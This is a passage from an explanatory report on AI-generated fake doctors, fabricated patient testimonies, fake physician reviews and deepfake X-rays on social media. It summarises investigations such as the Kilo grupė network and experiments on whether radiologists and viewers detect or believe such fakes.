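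allAfrica's *The Algorithm Will See You Now* (2026) gives a Kenyan example and a local explanation. The writer, Ummie Muturi, came across an AI-made doctor on TikTok who was recommending herbal supplements for polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal condition. Many Kenyans pay for care out of their own pockets and have little trust in the health system. A friendly doctor with a cheap remedy, who says that the medical establishment hides simple cures, will appeal to some of them. This is one writer's analysis rather than a survey, but it suggests why the same script might do better in some places than others.

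All these counts depend on somebody recognising a fake. Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) quotes the head of the American Medical Association, who suspects that many cases go unreported because the doctors are embarrassed. The television doctor Sanjay Gupta said that fakes of him promoting an Alzheimer's cure had deceived even some of his acquaintances.

### How the accounts earn money

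The most common arrangement in these investigations is to send viewers to a shop. An affiliate needs only an audience and a link, with no stock, warehouse or customer service department. The seller pays only when somebody buys and doesn't have to make any medical claims itself. In one of ESET's examples, a fake doctor promoted a "natural extract" as better than Ozempic, a diabetes drug that many people take to lose weight. The link led to an Amazon page for "relaxation drops" that made no such claim. As with the turmeric capsules, someone who checked only the shop would have found little wrong.

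Maldita.es also found 25 Instagram accounts that present AI-generated people as health advisers and carry Meta's blue verification badge. *当“AI神医”涌入社交平台* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), reports that the accounts had more than 5 million followers and 389 million video views, and earned commission on supplements sold through Amazon. One of them, a "Siberian village doctor" called Baba Matryona, promised a scientific way to reverse high blood pressure completely. Her profile linked to a shop selling hydration powder. TikTok's built-in shop also pays commission, and LiFO's *Το εργοστάσιο τεχνητής νοημοσύνης που πουλούσε συμπληρώματα στο TikTok Shop* (2026) describes how fake AI doctors used it to sell a little-known supplement brand.

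Sellers also use the comments to reach buyers. On the Kenyan account, women described their symptoms and the owner replied with directions to a page where they could pay. Muturi's comment warning that the doctor was AI-generated disappeared. Wang and colleagues found that some people judge a clip by its comments, so an account that deletes warnings and keeps grateful messages removes one of the few clues viewers have.

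E-books don't even have to be shipped. "Dr Alejandro Gómez" asked viewers to comment "NATURAL" to receive one, and hundreds of identical comments can make a video look popular. An Instagram character, "Sofía Salud en Casa", told more than 240,000 followers to put onion slices on the soles of their feet to remove toxins. She then offered her e-book at half price for 48 hours to thank them for their support, but the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that the price had always been €12.99.

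No sales figures for that book are public. If one follower in a thousand bought it, it would bring in about €3,100, and the file costs nothing to copy. That rate is a guess, and the true one could easily be ten times lower or higher.

Most of the 18 TikTok accounts that Science Feedback examined weren't openly selling anything, so their purpose is less clear. TikTok may be paying them through its Creator Rewards Program, which is open to creators in eight countries and requires at least 10,000 followers, 100,000 views in the previous 30 days and videos longer than a minute. Several of the accounts had many times the required number of followers, and all the videos that Science Feedback analysed were long enough. The accounts might therefore qualify, but Science Feedback doesn't report that any of them received money.

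The owner may instead plan to sell the account. Accounts like the 25 on Instagram may fetch €26,000, according to a source quoted by 澎湃新闻. The buyer gets an audience that already trusts a doctor, and can use it to sell pills, run a scam or spread political messages. An account that gives harmless advice about sleep and vegetables may therefore be worth as much to its owner as one that promotes a cancer cure, and it is less likely to attract complaints.

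### A company with more than 70 invented experts

Individuals with a laptop could have done all of this, but much larger operations buy advertising instead of waiting for an algorithm to recommend them. In December 2026, seven newsrooms published an investigation of Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company whose network sells diet apps, supplements and health devices. *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the newsrooms linked the company to more than 70 fake doctors and health experts and over 90 Facebook pages.

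One advertisement had the headline "Cardiologist Warns: Stop These 3 Habits" but cited a gynaecologist, Dr Miranda Harris. It led to an article by Alexandra Pierce, MD, which quoted an endocrinologist and a neurologist. All four doctors were fictitious, and all recommended a diet app called Beyond Body. Agreement among four doctors is more persuasive than one doctor's recommendation, and inventing the extra doctors costs little.

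The newsrooms analysed more than 30,000 of the network's advertisements. *Inside the Kiloverse*, by Indicator, the outlet that led the project, says that Meta showed the ads 443 million times in the European Union, and that eight in ten led to websites designed to look like health news. More than 3,000 of the ads quoted the same endocrinologist, "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman", who appeared in at least 40 different photographs. Some of the photographs were AI-generated and others were stock pictures, so part of this business would have been possible without AI.

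It began earlier. *New year, new scam* (Little, 2023), written for the American advocacy group Media Matters, criticised Kilo's weight-loss advertisements on TikTok in January 2023, a few months before AI-made images became common in fact-checks. AI has lowered the cost. Antipov describes an experiment by a Guardian journalist with no special technical skills. In one working day, for less than £100, she set up an online supplement shop and 12 virtual characters to advertise it, though she never opened the shop.

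Kilo's accounts are public, which is unusual in this field. It reported revenue of €404.3 million in 2025, up more than 70% from 2024, and spent €221.5 million on marketing. The revenue includes sales to customers who never saw a fake doctor. Indicator estimates that the advertisements in its sample cost between $4.5 million and $7.5 million, a few percent of one year's marketing budget. But former employees said that Kilo mainly targets the United States, and Meta doesn't publish comparable figures for advertisements there, so the sample probably misses much of the campaign.

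On 20 November, after journalists had sent their questions, Kilo announced it was suspending sales of five apps. It also said its future advertisements would need evidence for medical claims, genuine reviews and labels on synthetic content.

Affiliates buy advertisements too. *Clickbait Cures (2026)*, by the non-profit Reset Tech, examined the marketing of 390 health products in the EU. Health authorities had flagged a fifth of them as illegal or dangerous. The Social Science Research Council puts the total reach of the Facebook advertisements at almost 878 million, about twice the population of the EU, so the figure must count many people more than once.

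Some of these advertisements impersonated doctors, but the published totals don't separate AI-made fakes from stolen photographs. The Irish Times' *Facebook, Google ‘profited from adverts for illegal medicines’, report claims* (2026) reports that 1,221 of the 350,549 Facebook advertisements, only about one in 290, urged people with type 2 diabetes to stop taking metformin. These were among the most dangerous, because a patient who believed them could become seriously ill.

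### Who runs the accounts

Kilo is an exception because reporters had company records and former employees to work with. For most accounts, they have only what appears on the screen. Several of Science Feedback's 18 accounts had similar names, profile pictures and video designs, which could mean one person ran them. But people in this business copy one another's scripts and even whole videos, so a resemblance doesn't prove much. The website selling Sofía's €12.99 e-book provides better evidence, because a site linked to another AI-made character sold the same book and gave the same email address, which a rival would have little reason to copy.

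An account that seems to belong to an invented doctor may be run by a real one. Indicator's *A real doctor used a pseudonym to post viral health AI slop* traced an account promoting a diabetes book by "Dr. Kim Bado" to Hakim Bahdo, who heads the obstetrics and gynaecology department of a German hospital. He had used a false name and AI-made content. His medical qualifications do not guarantee that the advice was good.

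Earnings are just as hard to establish from outside. Follower and view counts are public, but the share of viewers who buy, the commission on each sale and the number of refunds are not. Antipov notes that even in the Kilo case, total sales through fake doctors and the number of customers harmed remain unknown. The companies that make the payments could answer some of these questions, because sellers must know whom to pay when a referral code is used, and TikTok must know where it sends its creator rewards.

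## Fabricated patient testimonies, photographs and scans

A fabricated testimony is a first-person account of illness or recovery attributed to a patient who doesn't exist or never said it. Sellers who use a fake doctor to tell viewers that a supplement works also want a patient to say "it worked for me". They once needed a customer, an actor or a stolen video for this, but now they can generate the patient the same way as the doctor and write the story of recovery themselves.

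### Why recovery stories are hard to check

Suppose a woman says in a video that she had migraines for ten years, started taking a mushroom powder in March and hasn't had one since May. To confirm this, a checker would need to know who she is, whether she really had migraines, what else she was taking and whether the headaches stopped. Nearly all of it happened at home or in a consulting room, and her medical records are confidential. Like the turmeric video, hers also leaves viewers to infer the main claim, that the powder stopped the migraines. (A later section covers how checkers put such claims into words.)

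Even if everything she says is true, the powder may have done nothing. Imagine a company that sells an inert capsule for back pain to 20,000 people. If 5% of people with back pain like theirs improve within a month whatever they take, then:

**20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 sincere success stories**

The company needs perhaps 30 of the 1,000 buyers who improved for its website, so 970 can refuse. The other 19,000 buyers have little reason to make a video. Someone could see that the capsule is useless only by following 20,000 similar people who didn't buy it and finding that about 1,000 of them improved too, which is information that testimonies don't include. If the capsule did work and doubled the rate to 10%, 2,000 buyers would improve, but the website would look the same.

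A seller who fabricates testimonials can have success stories ready on the day the product goes on sale, before anyone has bought it. Invented patients are also easier to manage than real ones. Someone who really took a pain-relief capsule may have had physiotherapy as well, or may want the video taken down when the pain comes back. An invented patient can credit the capsule alone, and the seller can present the patient as a tired new mother to one audience and a retired builder to another.

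Checking whether a patient is real matters most for diseases that rarely improve by themselves. If the company sold its capsule for advanced pancreatic cancer, hardly any of 20,000 buyers would recover, so a seller who wanted testimonies of recovery would probably have to invent them. Whether the patient is real is therefore one of the first things to check about a supposed cancer cure, whereas a real back-pain patient is little evidence that the capsule works.

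### AI-made patients in advertisements

*GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Dupré, 2026) describes a TikTok account called WellWithHer that posts AI-generated pictures of women in tears. GLP-1 drugs are a class of weight-loss injections that includes semaglutide, the ingredient in Ozempic. In one post, a woman cries in bed because her sister has found the injection pens she hid for six months. The next picture shows a loving text message from the sister above a reminder from an app called Enzo that the next dose is due. In another post, a woman cries in her office cubicle over a message from her daughter "Emma", who found the medicine in the fridge and wants her mother to be in the family photographs again.

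These posts contain few medical errors, because GLP-1 drugs do help people lose weight, but the woman, the sister and the daughter are fabricated. The posts also promote an app for recording doses, which isn't essential to the story.

*Scammers seem to be using deepfake and AI-generated influencers on TikTok* (Little, 2025) describes stories that make medical claims. An account called Wellness Welfare posted slideshows that opened with a couple embracing in a hospital bed. The next slides described their struggle to conceive and a diagnosis of polycystic ovary syndrome, which affects about one in ten women of childbearing age. The last slide showed a supplement that had supposedly helped manage the condition.

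Another account presented one AI-made woman in different videos as a doctor, a former Victoria's Secret model and the wife of Korea's highest-paid plastic surgeon. She praised an oil for hair growth, though no research supports it. Little ran a reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture, and found that other sellers had used the same woman in the same position and almost the same clothes. The accounts disappeared from TikTok within a week of the article.

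In some videos, the supposed doctor is also the patient. Full Fact's *Fake AI doctors endorse weight loss patches on social media* examines two videos of supposed doctors from Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, who stick on patches and become much thinner. The trust said it employed no clinicians by those names. Both videos showed signs with spelling mistakes, such as "Accident Bresicinency". One video carried Google's hidden watermark for AI-made content, but the other apparently didn't. Full Fact didn't investigate whether the patches work, but the NHS doesn't recommend them for obesity.

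Before-and-after pictures are persuasive because viewers feel they are seeing the result for themselves, but even a genuine pair doesn't show what caused the change. In 2021, Little found sellers editing their supplements into real people's weight-loss videos. Those people had actually lost weight, and any of them could have recognised the video and complained. When AI generates the pictures, there is no original for a fact-checker to find and no real person who could recognise their own pictures and complain.

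In cosmetic surgery the pictures matter more, because patients use them to judge how good a surgeon is. A fake result therefore misleads patients about what they are buying. Holender (2026), in *Patients Are Being Duped With Fake Before-and-After Plastic Surgery Photos*, reports on stolen, altered and AI-generated pictures of patients. Rahkonen (2026), in *Plastic Surgery Hopefuls Get Lured by Vicious Scam*, describes a scam based on AI-generated results that experts call "very persuasive".

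Like the fake doctor cases, these cases show that sellers use AI-made patients, but not how often or how much they sell this way. It is easier to judge whether such an advertisement is honest, because an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product", according to an executive at the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's watchdog, quoted in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026).

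### Fake reviews of doctors

Written testimonies are even easier to fabricate. Silverman reports that the Kilo network used scores of fake customer reviews and Reddit posts in addition to its fake doctors. However, the best data on fake reviews in health care are about reviews in which real doctors praised themselves.

Medical Economics' *Patients trust fake physician reviews more than real ones, study finds* (2026) summarises a study in the journal *Internet Research*, in which Aishwarya Deep Shukla and two co-authors analysed 5,000 reviews. They drew on 35,000 reviews from 2015 to 2017 on one Indian platform, of which they had verified 8,313 as fake. Doctors and clinic staff had written the fake reviews by exploiting a security flaw in the system that invited patients to review their appointments. The fake reviews were longer than genuine ones and contained more about symptoms, diagnoses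 and treatment. They also received more "helpful" votes and scored higher for trustworthiness.

The headline overstates the evidence, because the trust scores came from large language models rather than patients. The researchers cite marketing research in which such models' answers were close to those of real survey respondents, but acknowledge that the models can be biased. A model might favour longer and more detailed text, and the fakes were longer and more detailed than the genuine reviews. The "helpful" votes are better evidence because they came from users of the platform, although a clinic that writes its own reviews might also vote for them.

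*Online Doctor Reviews*, Shukla's 2019 doctoral thesis, which apparently draws on the same platform, explains how the researchers identified the fakes. The flaw went unnoticed for almost a year, and the researchers could match login records and devices to clinics and their employees, so they could identify a fake review by who had posted it, regardless of what it said. Reviews faked in other ways were still counted as genuine, so there were probably more fakes than they found. Other studies have relied on people's guesses, a website's own filter or fakes that they paid freelancers to write.

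Of the 181,951 reviews in the thesis, 14,616 (8%) were fake. The fake reviews averaged 0.56 helpful votes and the genuine ones 0.13. The difference in length was small (125 characters against 112), but Shukla had excluded reviews longer than 200 characters.

Shukla also had 200 people try to spot the fakes. They flagged genuine reviews slightly more often (11.7%) than fake ones (8.7%). Software that analysed only the wording flagged 14.3% of the fakes and 0.6% of the genuine reviews. In a batch of 1,000 reviews with 80 fakes, people would catch about 7 fakes and wrongly flag about 107 genuine reviews. The software would catch about 11 fakes, miss the other 69 and wrongly flag about 6 genuine reviews.

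Real patients have a good reason to leave out the clinical detail that readers may take as a sign of real experience. Shukla, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Nudging and Privacy Control on Online Physician Reviews*, note that privacy concerns may deter patients from sharing information that would help others. Someone inventing an illness has no such privacy to protect, and the platform has few ways to test the story because it can't ask for medical records.

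A few fakes can also make a large difference, because doctors often have few ratings. Shukla's thesis reports an average of 3.2 ratings per doctor on the website RateMDs, where about half the doctors had only one, compared with well over 40 for the average restaurant on Yelp. Shukla also studied a change in how visible patient recommendations were on the Indian platform, and found that showing them reduced demand for doctors who had none. That result concerns the number of recommendations, though, and doesn't show that a detailed story persuades people more than a plain statistic. To test that, researchers would have to describe the same treatment to two similar groups of readers, using a patient's story for one and a success rate for the other.

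Fake reviews can also be hostile. Medical Economics describes an American family doctor who found dozens of them, which subpoenas traced to another family doctor one county away. US rules now ban fake reviews. All the Indian data predate ChatGPT. Shukla sees the same patterns of length and detail today, but points out that AI helps honest patients write fuller reviews and helps cheats write more fake ones. If so, detail will become an even poorer guide to whether a reviewer is a real patient.

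### Can specialists recognise an AI-made scan?

An X-ray looks like much stronger evidence than a story. A fake X-ray could illustrate an invented recovery, support an insurance claim or mislead a doctor. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes fake scans from the separate problem of AI systems misreading genuine ones.

In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) tested 17 radiologists from six countries. The radiologists first diagnosed 154 X-rays and rated their quality, without knowing that ChatGPT had made half of them. When asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, seven (41%) mentioned AI-generated images. The researchers then revealed the study's purpose and asked the radiologists to sort the X-rays into real and fake. On average, they were right 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected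 from guessing.

Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no difference, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). Part of the problem was surprise, as 76% of the participants hadn't known that tools like ChatGPT could produce realistic X-rays (Blum, *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, 2026).

Two other teams ran similar tests. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) presents MedForensics, a collection of 116,000 medical images, half real and half from 12 AI image generators. It covers X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy and microscope images of tissue. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines chest X-rays made with newer general-purpose image models from OpenAI and Google.

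| Test | Readers | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tordjman, ChatGPT fakes | 17 radiologists | 77 fake and 77 real X-rays | 75% correct |
| Tordjman, fakes from a specialised chest X-ray model | The same 17 | 55 fake and 55 real X-rays | 70% correct |
| Li and colleagues | 3 specialists, each in their own field | 50 fake and 50 real of each type | 68.5% to 74.1% correct |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 radiologists | 1,280 fake and 320 real chest X-rays | Caught 45% of fakes, accepted 92.4% of real images |

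The scores in the last row depended heavily on how the researchers made the fakes. When the AI model worked only from a written description, the radiologists caught 56% of them. When it also had a healthy person's real X-ray to alter, they caught 34%. When the radiologists then saw the altered X-rays they had missed beside real ones showing the same disease, they picked out the fake about four times in five. Doctors don't normally have a matching real image for comparison, so that result is more useful for training than for daily work.

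False alarms would be a serious problem in a hospital, where fakes must be far rarer than in these tests. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 X-rays were fake and radiologists performed as they did in Wang and colleagues' study. They would catch four or five fakes but also flag about 75 genuine X-rays, so only about one warning in 18 would be right. After a few days of this, radiologists would probably become less suspicious and then miss more fakes.

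Software does better, at least on fakes like those it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a detector on part of MedForensics and tested it on the rest, where its accuracy averaged 91.6% and was 83.4% for X-rays. It was 86.6% accurate on eye images from a generator that was not in its training data. But the researchers had shrunk all the images to 256 by 256 pixels, much smaller than a hospital X-ray, and most of the fakes came from specialised research models. A fraudster would more likely use a general tool like the ones Wang and colleagues tested.

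### The case for worrying about fakes aimed at doctors

Chingarande (2026) argues in *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* that doctors are vulnerable to medical deepfakes in a different way from patients, who are the victims in most writing on the subject. A careful radiologist may question what a shadow on an X-ray means, but still assumes that the X-ray came from the patient, because medicine could not function if doctors checked the origin of every image. If the image is fake, sound reasoning leads to the wrong treatment, which the patient trusts because it comes from a doctor.

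Chingarande gives a hypothetical example of how fake scans could harm a patient. Intruders insert 47 fake images into a hospital's system, a radiologist sees a small growth in one of them, and a patient has a risky biopsy for a growth that does not exist.

The point about trust is convincing, but Chingarande goes too far in claiming that experts faced with such fakes become no better than laypeople at telling what is real. None of the three reader tests included laypeople, and the radiologists who knew to look for fakes did clearly better than chance. In Tordjman's study, 41% of radiologists noticed that there were any fakes, but Chingarande misreports this as the share of fake images they identified.

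All of this evidence comes from tests. RSNA warns that people could use invented fractures in lawsuits and that hackers could alter patients' records. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could turn their own healthy X-ray into apparent proof of illness for an insurer, but they didn't test whether an insurer would accept it. Chingarande acknowledges that nobody knows how often doctors encounter such fakes, but says a lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance when people are so bad at spotting them. That is fair, although the same argument would justify worrying about any fraud that is hard to detect.

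The precautions are easier to defend than the forecasts. RSNA proposes that X-ray equipment attach a digital signature, linked to the technologist, when an image is taken. A hospital could then check where the image came from without having to judge it by eye, and could also detect ordinary tampering and mix-ups. The signature would not help with an X-ray in a TikTok advertisement, where the seller only needs to convince people who have never read one.

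## What viewers notice and believe

A seller profits from a fake doctor only if some viewers believe the advice and act on it. Researchers have asked separately whether people can tell that a video is synthetic, whether it changes what they believe, and whether it changes what they do. The answers can differ, since a viewer may realise that the doctor is AI-made and still think turmeric is worth trying, or take the doctor for a real person and scroll past. Most of the research is about detection and belief, with very little about behaviour.

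### What health-advice videos show

Zarei, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Authority and the Rhetoric of Health Misinformation*, studied how 152 videos about nutrition and supplements make their advice seem credible. They started with influencers named in the 2021 report *The Disinformation Dozen*, gathered similar videos recommended by YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, and kept those from accounts with more than 100,000 followers. They gave an AI model each video's transcript and a set of still frames and had it answer 26 questions, such as whether anyone wore a white coat or used frightening language. To check the model, they coded 30 of the videos by hand. They report "strong agreement" but give no figure.

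The typical video shows one confident person talking to the camera in a studio or at home. Only one of the 152 videos was set in a clinic. White coats, which AI-made doctors usually wear, appeared in just 5% of the videos, or about seven. All the speakers in those videos claimed a professional title, but the number is too small to say much about what other features accompany white coats. Across all the videos, 55% had someone claiming a title such as doctor or expert, 38% showed medical charts or diagrams, 37% used fear or urgency, and 47% promoted a product or link.

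These features often appeared together. In each pair of figures below, the first is for videos with the feature named on the left and the second is for videos without it.

| Feature | Share of videos | Also used fear or urgency | Also criticised mainstream medicine | Also had a sales pitch or link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional title | 55% | 51% v 19% | 60% v 22% | Not reported |
| Books or certificates on display | 22% | 58% v 31% | 67% v 37% | 73% v 40% |
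| References to studies | 51% | 51% v 22% | 62% v 24% | 56% v 37% |
| Fear or urgency | 37% | – | 82% v 21% | 61% v 39% |

Of the videos with charts, 67% cited studies and about 54% criticised mainstream medicine. In this sample, the videos that cited research were more than twice as likely to use fear, although many people would take a citation as a sign of care.

Zarei and colleagues didn't check whether the advice was true, and they had no comparison group, such as hospital videos, which also feature charts, references and people with titles. The table therefore can't be used as a test for misinformation. It also doesn't show that a certificate on the wall persuades anyone, because showing that would take an experiment.

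### Can people tell that a voice or video is synthetic?

The clearest results are for voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans and tested the clones on 604 listeners.

About half the listeners heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. They hadn't been told that some of the voices were AI-made. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that person's voice, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener said "same person" only 11% of the time, so they weren't simply saying yes to everything.

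The other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, when guessing would have scored 50%. Mistaking a clone for a real person and mistaking a real person for AI could both harm a genuine doctor who posts videos.

The clips lasted about five seconds on average and listeners did better with longer ones, so a fake voice might be easier to detect in a one-minute health video. But voice generators have also improved. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* describes a study in which cloned voices sounded as realistic as human recordings. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, nevertheless found that people did better than chance at telling real faces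 and voices from AI-made ones. The two results are compatible because rating how realistic a voice sounds is a different task from deciding whether it is fake, and people can do better than chance and still make many mistakes.

Results for video vary more, largely because the fake videos themselves vary. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people barely beat chance at spotting fake videos of someone talking, and a large study of political speeches in which they were right at least 80% of the time. Fake health videos may be harder to spot than fake political speeches because viewers are less likely to know how a professor of public health talks than how a president does. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, note that people also do worse on a phone screen and when they agree with what the video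 says. Both are true of many people watching health clips.

Clark and Lewandowsky filmed an actor, made a second version with another man's face, and asked viewers whether the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). Viewers who had received no warning gave the real version 0.33 and the fake 0.27, so they couldn't tell the two apart. This result is rough because fewer than 40 people saw each version without a warning. With a different video, viewers rated the version generated entirely by AI as more likely to be fake than the real one.

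Familiarity with an accent may also help viewers spot fakes. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, showed British adults an AI-made woman who spoke with a British or an Indian accent. Viewers thought the British-accented version was more likely to be fake, perhaps because people notice small errors more easily in speech like their own. If that explanation is right, people who watch health videos in a second language may be easier to fool.

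In all these studies, researchers asked participants about fakes. TikTok viewers get no such prompt, and even most of the radiologists in Tordjman's X-ray test didn't mention AI until the researchers raised it. Test scores therefore probably overstate how often viewers notice a fake doctor, although viewers on a real feed can also see clues that are missing in a laboratory, such as an account's name and its other videos.

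### Does a fake doctor change what people believe?

In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for studies published up to April 2024. Out of 2,004 papers, they found 22 that examined how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behaviour. Many of these studies used deepfakes of politicians or celebrities. The deepfakes had effects such as lowering viewers' opinions of a politician or giving people false memories of films.

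The evidence is less clear that a deepfake works better than the same falsehood in writing. Only six of the 22 studies compared deepfakes with text. In two, people found the deepfake more credible, in two they didn't, and in the other two the deepfake created no more false memories than text did. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* that, in a later Irish experiment, deepfakes made by an undergraduate reduced people's willingness to vote for the politicians shown, but not consistently more than plain text did.

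These results may apply more to early deepfakes than to current ones. Only four of the 20 experiments in the review checked whether their deepfake looked convincing, so some of the weak effects could come from unconvincing fakes. Every study also measured its results straight after the video. A belief might fade within a week, or grow as people forget that they doubted its source.

*Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions* (Lee and Hameleers, 2025) describes the closest experiment on health. In May 2021, the researchers randomly assigned 308 American Facebook users to see one of three posts. One group read a claim by a fictional Dr Sarah Jones of the World Health Organization that drinking cold water after a meal causes cancer. Another group watched "Dr Jones" make the claim in a 38-second video of a research assistant whose face had been replaced with a real doctor's. The control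 group saw a post about a meteor shower. Everyone then rated three statements about the dangers of cold water, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

| Group | People | Average agreement (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Meteor shower | 100 | 2.41 |
| False claim as text | 105 | 2.63 |
| False claim from the fake doctor on video | 103 | 3.10 |

The video raised agreement by about 0.7 points over the control group, and that difference remained however the researchers analysed the data. The evidence for the half-point gap between video and text is much weaker. The gap was barely statistically significant when they adjusted for people's earlier beliefs about cancer (p = 0.048). Without the adjustment it wasn't significant (p = 0.122), so a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in eight if video and text worked equally well. The video's opening screen also showed the claim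 in writing before the doctor explained it, so repetition might account for some of the gap.

All three averages are below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so even in the video group the typical person disagreed that cold water is harmful. The fake doctor also didn't make people less willing to check the claim, since both groups that saw it averaged 4.68 out of 7.

The text and the video both named Dr Jones, so the experiment compares two formats, not two kinds of speaker. Apparently, no published trial has presented the same false health claim from a synthetic doctor, from a layperson and as plain text. Without a layperson for comparison, nobody can say how much of the video's effect came from the medical title and how much from watching a person talk.

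### The theory of borrowed authority

Malkoç (2026), in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, suggests that deepfakes of real doctors might be especially persuasive because people respond to a familiar doctor's face, voice and posture without much conscious thought. A deepfake could therefore transfer the trust the doctor has earned to a claim the doctor never made. Malkoç calls this "embodied authority transfer" and presents it as an untested hypothesis.

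The proposed experiment would present a claim as written text, through an anonymous avatar, and through a deepfake of a clinician whom people recognise. Malkoç predicts that belief and compliance will rise at each step, with the biggest increase between the avatar and the clinician.

The size of that last jump matters for policy. If viewers are persuaded mainly because they recognize the doctor, protecting doctors from impersonation would remove much of the danger. But if an anonymous avatar persuades people almost as well, sellers could switch to invented doctors.

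Sellers' choices give some support to the second possibility. Malkoç uses David Taylor-Robinson as an illustration, but few people who watched the "thermometer leg" video can have known who he was, and the Kilo network's doctors didn't exist. This is weak evidence, since sellers may choose invented doctors simply because they are cheap and can't object. A good version of the experiment would therefore ask participants whether they recognised the doctor. To separate the effect of medical authority from the effects of video and AI, it should also include a layperson reading the same script and a real recording of a doctor who has agreed to read it.

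Two experiments suggest that authority matters, though neither tests the theory directly. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* summarises one by Xie and Li, in which 120 people found it harder to recognise misleading AI-written health news when it came from an authoritative source. In the other, Spearing and colleagues showed viewers videos of an AI-made woman accusing a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A voice-over introduced her either as a respected local GP or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Viewers believed the GP's accusation considerably more, even though they thought the two videos equally likely to be deepfakes.

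That comparison is between a doctor and a convicted fraudster, so the difference could come mostly from distrust of the fraudster. The accusation also had nothing to do with medicine, and viewers might trust a GP as an honest witness for different reasons than they would trust her about diabetes.

### What happens when viewers know it is fake

An obvious remedy is to tell viewers that a video is a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in three experiments, none of them about health. In the first two, a fictional local government official appears to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. Some viewers first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated the man's guilt from −3 to +3.

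In the second experiment, with 275 people, viewers who saw the deepfake without a warning gave an average answer of 2.14, close to "probably yes". Warned viewers averaged 0.62 and the control group averaged −0.29, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect. Warned viewers still scored 0.60 standard deviations higher than the control group (95% interval 0.14–1.05), usually considered a medium-sized effect. In the first experiment, with 175 people, this difference was larger, at 0.96 (0.64–1.28).

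The third experiment had 223 participants and used an AI-generated vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat. Those who saw the deepfake with a warning gave an average of 1.04, compared with 2.00 for those who saw a real recording without one, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations (0.15–0.91). The experiment had no control group without a confession, so it can't show how much of the influence remained despite the warning.

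Some viewers didn't believe the warning, but the video also influenced viewers who did. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still judged the man guilty because of what he said in it.

This may be less irrational than it sounds. The man and his crime were fictional, and the video was almost the only information people had. They may have answered according to the story, just as someone can say who committed the murder in a film while knowing that it is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

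Spearing and colleagues gave participants more background in two experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. Participants first read a 399-word account of the hit-and-run, and most then watched the AI-made witness name the politician. The warning again reduced belief in the accusation without eliminating it. Its partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.126 in the first experiment and 0.060 in the second. Even when viewers had both the warning and the voice-over about fraud convictions, the video still had about half the influence it had with the GP introduction and no warning.

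These results may not carry over to health, partly because a health claim depends less on who is speaking than a confession does. Without a real confession, the main evidence of guilt is gone. A viewer who learns that a doctor is fake loses a reason to trust the advice, but still doesn't know whether honey raises testosterone. A label that only says "AI-generated" might therefore do less against a health claim than it did against the bribery confession. Spearing went further and warned viewers that the content was likely to be false.

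In a study of health text that *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* also covers, Sun and colleagues found that people considered information more reliable when it was labelled as human-made than when it was labelled as AI-made. An AI label could lower trust in good advice as well as bad.

The warnings in these experiments were also much harder to miss than those on real platforms. Spearing's warning filled the screen for at least five seconds before the video, whereas platforms often put their labels out of sight or don't add them at all.

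General warnings have a different drawback, because they can make viewers doubt real recordings too. Clark and Lewandowsky told some viewers only that deepfakes exist. This lowered the guilt rating for the deepfake from 2.14 to 0.73, but it also lowered the rating for the real recording from 2.18 to 1.49. A campaign that warns everyone about fake doctors could also make people doubt videos by real ones. Hameleers and Marquart, in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, found that people rated an authentic political speech as less credible after someone falsely called it misinformation or disinformation, although their views on the policy didn't change.

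### What people do, and who gets hurt

The experiments provide very little evidence about behaviour. Ching and colleagues found only one kind in their review, sharing, which researchers usually measured by asking people what they intended to do or remembered doing. No study followed viewers to see whether they bought a supplement or stopped taking a medicine. A randomised study by Loomba and colleagues found that misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines could make people less willing to get vaccinated. However, it tested ordinary online misinformation, and people don't always do what they tell a researcher they will.

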